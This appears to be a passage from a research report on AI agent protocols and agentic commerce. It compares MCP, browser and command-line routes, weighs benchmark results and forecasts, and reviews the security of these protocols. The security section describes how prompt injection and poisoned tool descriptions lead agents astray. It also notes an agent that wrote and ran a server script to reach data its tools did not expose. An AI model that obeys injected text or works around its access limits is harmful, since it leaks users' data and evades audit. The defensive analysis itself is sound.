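Shopify's figures have attracted the most attention, especially a 15-fold rise in orders. Finkelstein was counting orders that reach Shopify stores from AI search platforms, according to Digital Commerce 360 (2026). If someone asks ChatGPT for running shoes, follows a link and pays on the shop's website, that order is included. Nearly all of these orders therefore come from people who found a product through an assistant, and the figure is not evidence that agents are doing the buying.

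Shopify has also changed the starting point from one announcement to the next. The first figure below comes from PYMNTS's *Shopify President*, the second from The Logic, the third from EconoTimes' *Shopify AI Search Orders Reach Nearly 13 Times Year-Earlier Level* (2026), and the last from Rijo's *Shopify revenue gains 32% to $3.7bn as AI-referred orders rise 3.3x* (2026).

| Period | Orders from AI searches | Compared with |
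|---|---|---|
| To November 2025 | 11 times as many | January 2025 |
| To February 2026 | 15 times as many | January 2025 |
| First quarter of 2026 | Nearly 13 times as many | First quarter of 2025 |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 3.3 times as many | Third quarter of 2025 |

Finkelstein calls the base "small", and Shopify has not given a figure. If one order in 10,000 had come from an AI search in January 2025, a 15-fold rise would bring the share to about 0.15%, assuming total orders stayed the same. Traffic figures suggest a similar scale. Gillham's *UCP (Universal Commerce Protocol), Agentic Commerce Adoption* (2026) cites a study in which AI assistants accounted for less than 0.2% of visits to online shops, while Google's unpaid search results brought about 200 times as many.

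Year-on-year growth slowed sharply between the first and third quarters of 2026, as usually happens when a base gets larger. But 3.3 times is still fast compared with the 29% growth in Shopify's total sales.

Gillham also repeats a broader estimate that "AI and agents" drove $67 billion in sales in the week around Black Friday 2025. According to the same list of statistics, AI influenced one in five orders that week through product recommendations and customer service conversations. A shop's "you may also like" panel therefore seems to count as AI influence.

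### Twenty-six sites or five thousand?

In May 2026, PPC Land (2026) reported that 26 of more than 3 million websites had adopted UCP. That same month, UCP Checker (2026), a directory of shops that use UCP, had verified 5,294 of them, about 200 times as many.

The figure of 26 is not a usable estimate of how many shops support UCP. It came from Originality.ai, a company that makes tools for checking online content, which used a search service called PublicWWW to look for the address where UCP shops publish their profiles. PublicWWW mainly searches the code of web pages, so it may have missed shops that publish a profile without mentioning it on a page. UCP Checker counts a shop only after confirming that a valid profile exists at that address.

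Both methods also miss some of the largest sellers. Shops that sell through Google don't have to host a public profile, and Lumar's *UCP profile* found none at Target, Walmart, Wayfair or Etsy, all of which helped develop the standard.

The higher count has a different weakness. Every live profile that Lumar found was on Shopify, which turned UCP on by default for all its stores in June 2026. Since then, a count of profiles has mostly measured how many stores Shopify hosts, and many store owners may not know they support the standard. A profile also doesn't mean an agent can pay. According to Shopify's *Build commerce agents with UCP*, agents normally build a cart and then pass the customer to the merchant for payment, and only agents in a higher "trust tier" can complete the checkout themselves.

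### How much of x402's volume is real

Payments with x402, the stablecoin protocol, are on public ledgers, so outsiders can study them. But a test, a scheduled script and an AI agent all leave the same record. Some users also pay themselves, or send money around in a circle, to make a service look busy.

*Who's Actually Paying?* (Hodge, 2026), written for the blockchain analysis firm TRM Labs, is the most careful attempt to separate these. It starts with every payment handled by known x402 facilitators, the services that check payments and submit them to the blockchain. From May 2025 to about September 2026, these payments totaled $52.7 million, which Shopify's merchants sell in roughly an hour. There were 198.9 million transactions, averaging about 26 cents each.

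Hodge then removed addresses that paid themselves, bulk flows from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers. That left $25.62 million of likely trade, about half.

To estimate how much of this trade came from agents, Hodge applied a loose test and a strict one. The loose test counted a payer as an agent if its payments averaged under a dollar and varied in amount, since a script tends to pay the same price repeatedly. The strict test also required activity over several months, plus either an entry in a public registry of agents or payments to more than one seller. The loose test attributed 7.5% of the trade to agents, or about $1.9 million over some sixteen months, and the strict test 0.6%, or about $150,000.

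The range could be too low. An agent that buys the same data from one seller every day would fail both tests, and Hodge acknowledges that many agents may work like this. The range could also be too high, because the tests don't detect language models directly and a script that pays varying prices could pass.

Other estimates also suggest that the headline totals are misleading, but they differ on how much. Visa and the data firm Artemis put x402's volume at $15.0 million over 109.6 million transactions by 21 April 2026, after excluding tests and circular trading. Visa calls the average payment a fraction of a cent, but its totals imply an average of about 14 cents, so it may have meant the typical payment. The Defiant's *Visa's Sheffield Pegs Adjusted x402 Volume at $19M* reports that about 4,000 wallets accounted for about 90% of the spending in a joint Visa and Artemis analysis.

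Artemis classed an average of 64% of transactions between November 2025 and February 2026 as "gamed", according to Four Pillars' *x402 on Polygon*. Artemis keeps its exact method secret so that cheats can't work around it, so nobody else can check it. For one 30-day period, CryptoRank's *Analysts temper hype on x402, agentic AI commerce growth* lists totals of $24 million, about $3 million and less than $2 million from three trackers.

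### Purchases that nobody approved

For ordinary shopping, the evidence that agents buy without approval comes mostly from pilots. Visa announced in December 2025 that partners had completed "hundreds" of agent-initiated payments, but a person can still approve a payment that an agent initiates. In March 2026 Mastercard and the bank Santander completed what they called Europe's first live payment by an AI agent, in a controlled environment, and Mastercard said it was not a commercial rollout. Alibaba's payment protocol lets users set conditions in advance and leave the agent to pay later. The 120 million Alipay transactions may include some payments made this way, but Forrester gives no breakdown.

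Payments between programs are firmer evidence that agents are buying things, though the amounts are small. x402 is one protocol for these payments, and Stripe and the blockchain company Tempo launched another, the Machine Payments Protocol, in March 2026. Visa counted 115,000 transactions on it in its first few weeks, totaling about $25,000. These payments typically buy data or computing power, and the buyers are more often developers than shoppers. Agents do buy things unsupervised, but nobody has published evidence that this is common among consumers.

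*AI 2027* expected people to be reluctant at first to let AI make purchases for them, and twenty months after it appeared, that reluctance is plain. Gillham cites a survey in which 51% of American consumers said they would not trust AI at all to automate purchases. The scenario allowed several years for small automatic purchases to become normal, so it is too early to count that part of the forecast as wrong.

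But it treated trust in the assistant as the obstacle, which looks incomplete. Instant Checkout required very little trust because the user confirmed every order, yet people still preferred to pay at the shop. Better models alone would not have let a Walmart customer get their items in one delivery or made a retailer willing to let someone else run its checkout.

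## Did the protocols make agents more capable?

Instant Checkout failed largely for commercial reasons, so it is weak evidence about how well agents work once connected. Capability includes reach, reliability and skill. Reach is the set of systems an agent can access, such as a calendar or a payment system. Reliability is how often it succeeds at tasks within its reach. Skill is what the model can work out, such as which of two clashing meetings to move.

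A protocol extends an agent's reach when it connects the agent to a system it could not otherwise access. It may also improve reliability, because entering a date in a labelled field leaves less room for error than clicking through a pop-up calendar. It cannot add skill, since the model is the same with or without the protocol, and it can make the model perform worse if it fills the context with descriptions of tools the task doesn't need.

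To isolate a protocol's effect, researchers would have to give the same model the same tasks and permissions, and vary only whether it uses the software through MCP, a browser, the command line or an ordinary API.

### One model, four routes

The closest approach to this test comes from staff at ServiceNow, whose software companies use to manage IT requests. Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues (2026), in *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation*, set agents 729 tasks on ServiceNow, the software-development platform GitLab and the business-records system ERPNext. For the MCP route they took widely used open-source servers and left them unmodified. These are the results for Claude Sonnet 4.6:

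| Route | Success on all 729 tasks | Cost per task | Success on the 444 tasks that the MCP tools covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ready-made MCP tools | 32.9% | $0.51 | 51.6% |
| Browser | 72.2% | $3.29 | 69.6% |
| Command line | 72.7% | $0.56 | 72.7% |
| One general tool for the platform's API | 73.5% | $0.15 | – |

The MCP agent did badly mainly because it lacked the right tools. When asked to order an iPad, it found the item in ServiceNow's catalogue but had no tool for placing an order, so it opened a support ticket instead. The ServiceNow server offered 83 tools, but 210 of the 330 ServiceNow tasks needed a function that none of them provided. Even suitable tools were often too narrow. For example, a tool for reporting an incident might accept a handful of fields when the underlying API accepts dozens.

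The difference in results came from the tools that the MCP server's developer chose to offer. The last row of the table shows that the message format was not the problem. The general tool could send any request to the platform's API, and an MCP server could offer a tool just like it. The browser agent controlled its browser through an MCP server, so agents using MCP produced both the worst result in the table and one of the good ones.

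An agent confined to these MCP tools would therefore have been able to do less than one with a browser. Few products confine their agents this way. Cowork, for example, uses the browser when it has no connector. Having several routes can help, because they fail on different tasks. On ServiceNow, agents solved 55 tasks with the command line that they failed with the browser, and 51 the other way round. An agent that always picked the right route of the two would have succeeded on 89.1% of tasks.

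Sonnet 4.6 fell well short of that when Bechard and colleagues gave it both routes. It scored 72.1%, slightly below its score with either route alone, partly because it spent dozens of browser steps on filtering jobs that needed only a few API calls. The stronger Claude Opus 4.6 was better at choosing between the routes and gained more from having both, scoring 83.0%, compared with 79.1% with the command line alone and 77.6% with the browser alone.

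The browser's success rate fits the assumption behind *AI 2027* that a capable agent can use whatever a person can use, but its cost fits less well. A task costs $3.29 through the browser and $0.56 through the command line, so the same budget pays for almost six times as many tasks through the command line, which matters to anyone who wants to run many agents.

### Shops, desktops and simulated worlds

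Other comparisons differ on which route succeeds more often. In *MCP vs RAG vs NLWeb vs HTML*, Steiner, Peeters and Bizer (2025) built four simulated electronics shops and gave agents 91 jobs, such as finding the cheapest graphics card or completing a checkout. Averaged over four models, agents that read and clicked through the web pages completed 57% of the jobs, and agents that used the shops' MCP servers completed 62%. The MCP agents were also faster, taking 62 seconds a job compared with 291.

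Part of this advantage came from better search. The MCP servers matched products by meaning, while the web agents had to browse or use the shops' own search boxes. The web agents did slightly better on vague requests, such as one for a keyboard suited to remote work. MCP's lead was clearest in filling carts and checking out, where an exact command replaces a series of forms.

On desktop software, agents have done worse with MCP alone than with the screen alone, but adding MCP to screen use has helped. In *MCPWorld* (2025), agents succeeded on 53% of tasks with MCP only, 71% with the screen only and 75% with both. *OSWorld-MCP* (2025) also found that giving some MCP tools to agents that operate the screen raised accuracy and cut the number of steps for most models.

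Results for the command line are similarly mixed. In *OpenComputer* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded on 73.0% of a set of desktop tasks by operating the screen, taking 622 seconds a task, and on 67.2% through the command line, taking 141 seconds a task. *GUI vs. CLI* (2026), which compared the two on 440 tasks, suggests that the screen led partly because an application's menus and dialogue boxes guide the agent through the steps, which helped with presentations, audio and messaging.

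In all of these studies, the agents had different operations available on each route. Shi, Pang and Li (2026) removed that difference in *Matched Capabilities, Different Behaviors*. For each of three simulated environments, they wrote a single list of permitted actions and presented it either as MCP-style tools or as typed commands. The software behind both versions carried out the actions identically.

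The way tools were presented still affected scores, but neither format was consistently better. Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model, scored 20.1% on household chores with MCP-style tools and 56.7% with commands, but in a simulated shop it scored 64.4% with MCP-style tools and 59.5% with commands. DeepSeek-v4-Flash, which had the best scores in two of the three environments, showed a difference of less than four points between formats in all three. Gemini 2.5 Flash, also a strong model, still scored about ten points higher on the chores with MCP-style tools.

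In *Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists*, Aggarwal and Welleck (2026) had Gemini Flash models navigate 3D scenes and pick out objects in video, either by clicking on a screen or by calling the same operations through an API. Scores for the two methods were within four points of each other on all four sets of tasks, and clicking scored higher on two. Aggarwal and Welleck think the gap has closed as models have improved. Their tasks are very different from office work, but the results agree with what Bechard and colleagues found for browsers and command lines.

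On this evidence, agents are faster and usually cheaper to run when they use structured connections instead of operating a screen. Whether they succeed more often depends on the model and on how good the tools are.

### Benchmarks built on real MCP servers

Several benchmarks test how well models use MCP itself. *MCP-Universe* (2025) was among the earliest to use real servers, and it checks some answers against live data because the correct answers change over time. *MCP-Atlas* (2026) is much larger, with 1,000 tasks on 36 servers that offer 220 tools. It mixes the tools needed for each task with plausible but unnecessary ones, to test whether a model can find the right ones.

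*The Tool Decathlon* (2025), known as Toolathlon, has 108 long tasks across 32 applications. Its instructions are often vague, like a real user's. One of the models tested needed about 27 rounds of tool calls for a typical task. When the benchmark was released, the best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, completed 38.6% of the tasks. Models tended to lose track of long histories and of errors that tools had returned.

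*MCPMark* (2025) also measures consistency by running each task four times. On one server's tasks, GPT-5 succeeded in 42% of attempts. It solved half the tasks at least once but only 32% of the tasks all four times, and the second figure matters more to someone who relies on an agent for a routine job.

Scores like these rise as companies release better models, so the rise does not measure what MCP contributed. The smaller versions of GPT-5 were tested with the same server and the same tasks, and GPT-5 mini succeeded in 16% of attempts while GPT-5 nano succeeded in under 4%. The protocol was identical, so the difference came from the models. A newer model will likewise do better because it plans better, recovers from more errors or has had more practice with tools in training.

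Agents that operate screens improved greatly over the same years without needing MCP. Crediting the protocol with part of a rise in benchmark scores would require testing old and new models with and without MCP, and finding that MCP raised the new models' scores by more.

### What tool descriptions cost

A model has to read a description of each tool before using it. Developers measure the length of these descriptions in tokens, which are short pieces of text, often parts of words. AIMultiple, a research and consulting firm, estimates that a basic tool description takes about 150 tokens. At that rate, descriptions would take up 750 tokens for an agent with five tools and 45,000 for one with 300.

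Because a model retains nothing between requests, many agent programs send all the descriptions again at every step. Suppose a job takes 20 steps and the model can read at most 200,000 tokens at once:

| | 5 tools | 300 tools |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions in each request | 750 tokens | 45,000 tokens |
| Share of what the model can read | 0.4% | 22.5% |
| Total sent over 20 steps | 15,000 tokens | 900,000 tokens |

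AI companies charge less for text they have just processed. With a 90% discount on the repeats, the 900,000 tokens would cost about as much as 130,500 at full price. The descriptions still take up the same space in the model's context window, however, and draw some of its attention away from the user's documents. Long MCP prompts may have caused some of the errors in *MCPWorld*, where adding MCP to screen control lowered success on tasks of five to ten steps.

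Tool results take up space too. Anthropic's *Code execution with MCP*, from November 2025, gives the example of attaching a meeting transcript from Google Drive to a customer's record in Salesforce. The model reads the transcript from one tool and then writes it all out again for the other. For a two-hour meeting, this could add 50,000 tokens, and the model might make a mistake copying it.

With tool search, an agent no longer has to load hundreds of tool descriptions it will never use. It starts with a single tool for finding others. When it needs Salesforce, for example, it searches for "salesforce" and loads only the matching descriptions. The agent may still fail to find a tool it needs.

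Calling tools from code deals with both problems. The agent program presents each MCP tool as a function in a file. The model opens only the files it needs and writes a short script. That script can move the transcript from Google Drive to Salesforce, so the model never has to read it. It can also filter a spreadsheet of 10,000 rows and show the model only five.

In Anthropic's example, this reduced token use from 150,000 to 2,000, a saving of 98.7%. AIMultiple calculates that an agent with 1,000 tools would also start at 150,000 tokens, so the percentage describes an agent with unusually many tools. An agent with five tools has only 750 tokens of descriptions to save. Unlike direct tool calls, running model-written code also requires a sandbox, limits on computing resources and monitoring.

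Loading descriptions on demand saved less in a later measurement. In *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026), Alier Forment, Casañ Guerrero and colleagues connected five agent programs to GitHub's MCP server, which has 44 tools. Four of the programs sent all 44 descriptions with every request, and their successful runs used a median of about 217,000 tokens. The fifth, Hermes, fetched descriptions when the model asked for them and used about 71,000 tokens, roughly a third as many.

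The lower figure comes from only four successful runs, and Hermes also used fewer tokens than most of the others when it had no MCP server. Fetching on demand probably explains some of the difference, but a fair test would compare the same program with and without it.

### Do coding agents need MCP?

If the command line works as well as MCP, developers have little reason to use tool descriptions. In *Code execution with MCP*, Willison (2025) reported that he no longer used MCP with coding agents because command-line programs and code libraries did the same jobs better. Models are trained on an enormous number of shell commands, so they can often use such programs without reading a description.

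Alier Forment and colleagues tested this on a routine software task. The agent had to find a reported problem on GitHub, apply a fix, submit it for review and count some files. Two agent programs without MCP support completed all eight of their runs. Among the five programs that could work with or without MCP, three of 19 runs failed with it and three of 19 without it. Repeated runs again produced equal numbers of failures.

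The two programs without MCP support also used far fewer tokens than the other five, even when none of them had a server attached. But those two are deliberately minimal in other ways, so the difference doesn't measure how many tokens MCP support adds. In the programs that support both MCP and the command line, MCP used from 0.43 to 29 times as many tokens as the command line, with a median of 0.93. That range is too wide to show a typical increase or decrease.

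GitHub is close to the best case for the command line because it has a mature command-line program that models can already use well. Plenty of business software has no comparable program. The user may also have no command line. Someone who talks to an assistant on a phone won't install software and create an API key, but may well press a button that connects a calendar. Without MCP, that user's agent would have to work through a browser, which is slower, or go without the connection.

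Companies also want to control what an agent may do. *MCP vs CLI for AI Agents* (2026) rates the command line better on setup, speed and cost, and MCP better on security, governance and scale. An MCP server exposes only the operations its developer listed, whereas a command line lets an agent do everything the account can do. However, the paper assumes unrestricted command-line access, which a careful company would not allow.

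Bechard and colleagues accept that listed tools are easier to restrict and audit, but they would rely mainly on controls that apply whatever commands the agent writes. A company can give the agent an account that can only read certain records, run it in a sandbox that can contact only one platform, and log every request. Bechard and colleagues did not test this arrangement against an attacker.

The experiment also shows that limiting an agent's tools can fail to limit its access to data. On 12 ServiceNow tasks, the MCP agent had no tool for the data it needed, so it got the data by using its other tools to create and run a script on ServiceNow's server. The script was harder to audit than a direct request would have been.

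The reply to Willison is therefore more convincing about ready-made connections than about permissions. It also implies that MCP adds most to the agents that ordinary people and businesses use, and least to a monolithic lab agent like OpenBrain's, because that agent works on its own company's systems.

### OSWorld forecasts and results

*AI 2027* made a testable forecast about screen-operating agents. It used OSWorld, a benchmark of 361 tasks on a working computer, such as editing a spreadsheet, retouching an image or sending an email. In a footnote, *AI 2027* predicted that agents would score 65% in mid-2025, up from 38% for OpenAI's Operator. According to *Agents lag behind AI 2027′s schedule*, this was one of only two concrete numerical predictions in that chapter. *AI 2027* also predicted that unreleased models would reach 80% by December 2025.

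Publicly reported agents reached both scores late. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 61.4% at the end of September 2025, and an agent built on GPT-5 reached 69.9% a few days later. *杭州AI团队登顶全球权威测试榜单* (沈, 2026), a newspaper report from Hangzhou, gives the best result at the end of 2025 as 72.6%, the first above the human average. The record rose to 83.6% in May 2026 and 90.2% in August.

The scenario was therefore a few months early on each score, though a company may have passed 80% privately before anyone did in public. The comparison is approximate because the actual scores come from OSWorld-Verified, a corrected version of the test released after the forecast. Users of the forecasting site Metaculus did better. In June 2025, the median of 11 forecasters on its question *What will be the best performance on OSWorld by December 31st 2025?* (2024) was 72.3%, almost exactly the eventual result.

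Most of this progress came by the route *AI 2027* described. In August 2026 Claude Fable 5 scored 86.0% using only the screen, mouse and keyboard, according to Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), which copies the official results. Agents passed the scenario's 80% mark without a protocol. The 90.2% score came from Intelligence Indeed, a Hangzhou company that credits the software it built around the model as much as the model itself.

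Some strong agents now combine the screen with typed commands. *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026) describes one that scored 79.5% this way, and the combination let it finish jobs in fewer steps. In *Towards Universal Digital Agents* (2026), GPT-5.5 scored 78.7% through the screen but 54.0% as a coding agent with only a command line. An audit raised the command-line score to 71.8%, so much of the gap came from how the benchmark graded the work.

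Such marking errors are common. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Qian, 2026) examined 150 runs that five benchmarks had marked as failures and found that 15.3% of those verdicts were wrong, because the checker rejected a valid answer or the task was broken. Scores can also be too high when a benchmark ignores how an agent reached its result. When *OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026) scored the intermediate steps as well as the outcome, Claude Opus 5's score fell from 83.4% to 75.7%.

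Longer jobs remain much harder. OSWorld 2.0, a newer test of extended work, gives partial credit for unfinished tasks. In a run listed by Steel.dev, Claude Opus 5 earned 68.3% of the credit but fully completed only 31.4% of the tasks. The best partial score on Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* is 77.9%, for Claude Fable 5.1. Screen control is also still slow. GPT-6 Astra took about 40 minutes per task to score 72.6%, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

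OSWorld's designers chose tasks that people do on a screen, so the benchmark can't show whether agents in ordinary use work through the screen or through structured calls. A company that wants an agent to update 10,000 customer records has good reason to avoid the screen, and *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) recommends structured calls wherever they are good enough, with the screen as a fallback.

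## Why does connecting an agent expose it, and what do the fixes cover?

A structured call spares an agent from working through menus and forms, but the result still joins the text the model uses to choose its next step. That text may already include the user's request, the developer's instructions, dozens of tool descriptions, some emails and a news article. Unlike a spreadsheet program, a language model might obey a sentence in the data it is given, because AI companies train it to follow written instructions.

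*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) traces prompt injection to the way a model receives the user's request and a stranger's email as one sequence of tokens, so it cannot reliably judge an instruction by its origin. Willison named the problem after SQL injection, in which a database runs part of a visitor's input as a command. Programmers can prevent most SQL injection by sending the command and the input separately, but language models have no equally dependable separation. Developers can label outside text as untrusted and train models to ignore instructions in it, but this only makes mistakes rarer.

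### Three conditions that are dangerous together

A misled agent can steal data only if it has data to steal and somewhere to send it. Willison therefore warns against combining three things:

- access to private data
- exposure to content that an outsider could have written
- a way to send information out

The assistant that prepares for a meeting meets all three conditions if it reads the user's mailbox, looks up news about the client and emails the briefing to colleagues. If it could not send anything, it could still produce a bad briefing, but it could not pass the user's emails to a stranger. The three conditions only describe data theft. An agent that can delete files or spend money could do damage without access to any private data.

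As an agent gains connections, it tends to end up meeting all three conditions: access to private data, exposure to text from strangers, and a way to send data out. Suppose a company gives an agent read-only access to its sales records, which supplies private data and perhaps nothing else. If someone later adds web search, the agent also reads strangers' pages and sends text to an outside service with each search. A review of either connection alone might find nothing wrong. A mailbox meets all three conditions by itself.

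Willison objects that MCP encourages people to mix tools from different sources. A company that sells a finished product can examine the whole combination and block the route by which data could leak. Vendors had done this for almost all of the 17 cases Willison lists, 11 of which predate MCP's release. Nobody does it for combinations that users put together themselves. Willison advises those users to avoid having all three conditions at once, but following that advice would rule out much of what makes an assistant useful.

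### How often do models give in?

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a large public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts to manipulate agents through outside content such as emails, documents and code. They succeeded 8,648 times, or in 3.2% of attempts. The attacks worked on all 13 models, with success rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

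Even a 0.5% success rate is high if an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, 200 attempts would give a 63% chance of at least one success. Real attempts are not independent, and the competitors were trying hard, so these rates are not the odds that an ordinary web page will mislead an agent. The models tested are also about a year old.

The competition covered agents that called tools, wrote code and operated computers. An agent that avoids MCP and works through the screen still reads text that other people wrote.

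### Misleading tool descriptions

A server's tool descriptions enter the model's context before it calls any tool, and a dishonest operator can write instructions into them. Those instructions stay in context even if the model never uses the tool they describe, so they can affect how the model uses tools from other, honest servers, which puts everything the agent can reach at risk.

In *MCPTox*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) measured this with 1,348 test cases based on 45 real servers and 353 of their tools. The misleading descriptions succeeded in 36.5% of cases on average across 20 model settings. The highest rate was 72.8%, for OpenAI's o1-mini. Models hardly ever recognised the problem. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused most often, but in less than 3% of cases. When an attempt failed, it was usually because the model ignored the instruction.

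These rates apply once a user has connected a dishonest server, and do not measure how common such servers are. They may also understate how easily the descriptions influenced models, because Wang and colleagues counted an attempt as a failure if the model tried to run the misleading tool itself. This accounted for 18.9% of failures.

Wang and colleagues found that stronger models were often easier to mislead, and suggested this is because they follow instructions better. The evidence is clearest for reasoning, which lets a model work through a problem before answering. Turning it on raised the attacks' success rate by 22 to 35 percentage points in all four sizes of the Qwen3 model. Size had a less regular effect. With reasoning on, the rate was 41.8% for the 8-billion-parameter version, 27.1% for 14 billion, 58.5% for 32 billion and 50.6% for 235 billion.

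The 2026 competition used newer models and a different kind of attack, and its attacks succeeded far less often. Companies may have trained those models to resist outside instructions, but the two tests are too different to measure any improvement. Wang and colleagues also took attacks that an older benchmark had placed in tool results and moved them into tool descriptions, where they almost never worked. A model's score on one class of attack is therefore a poor guide to how it will handle another.

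Wang and colleagues suggest three defences: scanning descriptions when a user connects a server, isolating servers from unknown operators, and checking that each call fits what the user asked for. They did not test how well these work. Checking each call is the most promising in principle, because it would catch a wrong action whatever text had prompted it. But the checking program has to interpret the user's request, and if it is another language model, it can make mistakes too.

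### Servers that change after approval

After a user approves a calendar server, its operator, or someone who takes over the operator's account, can change what its tools do or the tool descriptions the model reads. The new version keeps whatever access the user gave the old one.

The usual defence is to pin the tool definitions. Software saves a copy of the approved definitions and raises an alert if the server sends different ones. Dhamsania (2026), in *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times*, reports that Microsoft recommends keeping a registry for this purpose. Honest operators also change their tools, so someone has to review the alerts.

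Pinning covers a tool's definition but not the code behind it. The operator of a remote server can change what the tool does with the user's data without changing its description. If the server runs on the user's computer, installing one exact version of the software prevents much of this risk.

Servers also come and go quickly. *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) confirmed 464 public MCP servers in one scan in July 2026 and found that 41.6% of them had disappeared three days later. Padilla takes this as a sign that developers release servers without a security review. Many of the missing servers may have been experiments on free hosting, and a few of the riskiest may have gone offline because someone noticed the risk. Whatever the reason, approving a server means less when it may disappear within days.

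### Borrowed authority

An MCP server often holds a password or token for the system behind it, such as a customer database. If the server doesn't check who is calling, any caller gets all the access that the password or token gives. Security engineers call such a program a confused deputy. Wiz's *The risk hiding behind exposed MCP servers* points out that the database receives a valid request from a program it trusts, so no failed logins raise an alarm.

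The agent can also be a confused deputy. It acts with the user's permissions, and prompt injection can let whoever wrote a web page the agent reads use those permissions.

The main defence is to give each program as little access as possible, for as short a time as possible. According to Dhamsania, Microsoft does this even for traffic inside its own network, and warns against granting full access to a mailbox when read access would be enough. These limits reduce the damage from a mistake but don't prevent it. A read-only agent can't delete a user's emails, but it can still leak them if it has another way to send information out.

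### Missing authentication

Authentication lets a server verify who is calling it. If a server lacks authentication, anyone on the internet who finds it can use its tools without first manipulating a model.

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made the most careful count in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*. They took 28,715 candidate addresses from search engines that index internet-connected machines, sent each one an MCP opening message, and kept the 7,973 that replied correctly. They checked a random 100 of these by hand, and 99 were real MCP servers.

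Padilla's scans, Wiz's study of cloud systems and two other sources give different figures. Goldberg's *Exposing the Unseen* sampled public servers for the security company Knostic. Aleinikov's *MCP Server Security Best Practices (2026)* used data from AllMCPs, a directory of servers.

| Source | Servers tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | 7,973 live remote servers | 40.55% had no authentication, 29% used fixed keys or tokens, 30.45% used OAuth |
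| Padilla | 414 public servers | 91.8% did not use OAuth |
| Aleinikov | 8,774 servers in one directory | 53% listed their tools to anyone |
| Goldberg | 119, from 1,862 found | All listed their tools to anyone |
| Wiz | Exposed servers in organisations' cloud systems | About 70% listed their tools to anyone, and about 42% returned real data |

OAuth is the system behind many "sign in with" buttons. The user logs in with a service they trust, and that service gives the application a token for limited access, so the application never learns the password. A server without OAuth may still require a key. In the count by Zhou and colleagues, 69.55% of servers did not use OAuth, but only 40.55% had no authentication at all. Padilla's 91.8% should be compared with the 69.55%.

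A well-built server can also show its tool list to anyone and still reject their calls, which helps explain the gap between Wiz's 70% and 42%. According to Aleinikov's headline, 53% of servers have "zero auth", but the test behind that figure only involved requesting the list. AllMCPs ran the test on 30 November 2026 and shared the results directly with Aleinikov, so other researchers can't easily check them. The 53% in Nordic APIs' *10 Interesting MCP Statistics* is unrelated. It comes from the security company Astrix, which found that 53% of 5,200 servers relied on long-lived keys.

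Many open servers hold nothing worth stealing. Most of those that Zhou and colleagues examined were tests or demonstrations, but one, meant for a company's internal use, gave access to more than 5,000 customer records. Wiz estimates that about 10% of exposed servers provide a way into a sensitive system. Some may be decoys. Censys' *MCP Servers on the Internet* describes one that seemed to be publishing a company's production secrets but was most likely a trap for attackers or a fabricated test.

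Requiring a login doesn't guarantee that a server is secure. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 servers that used OAuth and found at least one flaw in every one, 325 in all. Some flaws could have let an attacker take over a user's account. The 119 were not a random sample, however. Strict company access controls forced the team to exclude another 316 servers, which may well have been among the best protected.

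### Ordinary software faults

Some weaknesses have nothing to do with language models. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) examined 119 entries from the public catalogue of software flaws and confirmed that 24 concerned MCP. Most of the 24 had one of the two highest severity ratings. They were mainly familiar mistakes, such as running an input as a command or letting a caller reach files outside the permitted folder. They affected applications and development kits as well as servers.

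Trend Micro's *Hunt Them All* estimates that between 3.1% and 8.6% of more than 19,000 MCP server projects contain a flaw that an attacker could exploit. Trend Micro used AI to search the code, and only 4.1% of the flaws the AI reported were exploitable, so a count of raw alerts would greatly overstate the problem.

Programmers know how to prevent and repair these faults, but thousands of small teams each have to do it on their own server.

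### False identity between agents and in payments

An agent that delegates a job to an impostor hands over whatever data came with the job, and if a shop accepts an impostor's order, someone pays for goods they never wanted. A2A's signed agent cards and AP2's signed mandates defend against such impostors, but they fail if a thief gets the signing key or the recipient trusts the wrong key.

Neither signature stops prompt injection, since a genuine agent can act on a misleading web page and still sign its order correctly. AP2's spending limits help more against this than its signatures do.

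How often impostors succeed is unknown. Zhou and colleagues, Padilla, Wiz and Censys all scanned MCP servers, but none counted how many A2A agents sign their cards or how many shops check mandates.

MCP long allowed an application to register itself with a login service automatically, which is convenient when thousands of applications may want to connect. But a service with weak checks can accept an application under a false name or send a user's access to the wrong place. Zhou and colleagues found flaws of this kind in 96.6% of the 119 servers they tested.

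### How MCP's authorisation rules developed

MCP began as a way to connect programs on one computer, where a login seemed unnecessary. Each later version added rules for remote servers:

| Version | What changed |
|---|---|
| November 2024 | No authorisation rules |
| March 2025 | Remote servers that require authorisation should use OAuth 2.1 |
| June 2025 | Each token must be for one particular server, so that a dishonest server can't use it elsewhere |
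| November 2025 | Applications should preferably identify themselves with a document at a web address their maker controls |
| July 2026 | Automatic registration is on its way out, and applications must keep the credentials from different login services apart |

The July version also covers applications that use several login services and might mistake one service's reply for another's. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) recommends that a login service put its name in the reply, and requires the application to check any name that is there. If a service leaves its name out, which the rules allow, the application has nothing to check. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, the changes make it less likely that one service will accept credentials meant for another.

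None of these versions requires servers to ask for a login, and their login rules apply only when an operator chooses to require one. A new version also does not update servers that are already running. Wiz found that nearly all the exposed servers it examined still used the original 2024 version. In April 2026, Censys found that 89.4% of 12,520 public services used the March 2025 version, though a server that accepts that version may still not require a login. The two companies looked at different servers, and their scanners may also have proposed different versions, since the old opening exchange let the scanner and server settle on a version both supported.

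### Does the newest version leave more to server operators?

In *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, Kale (2026) argues that the July version of the spec moves enforcement from the protocol to the people who run servers and applications. Operators could previously tie permissions to a session, but each request is now independent, so the server has to check every one.

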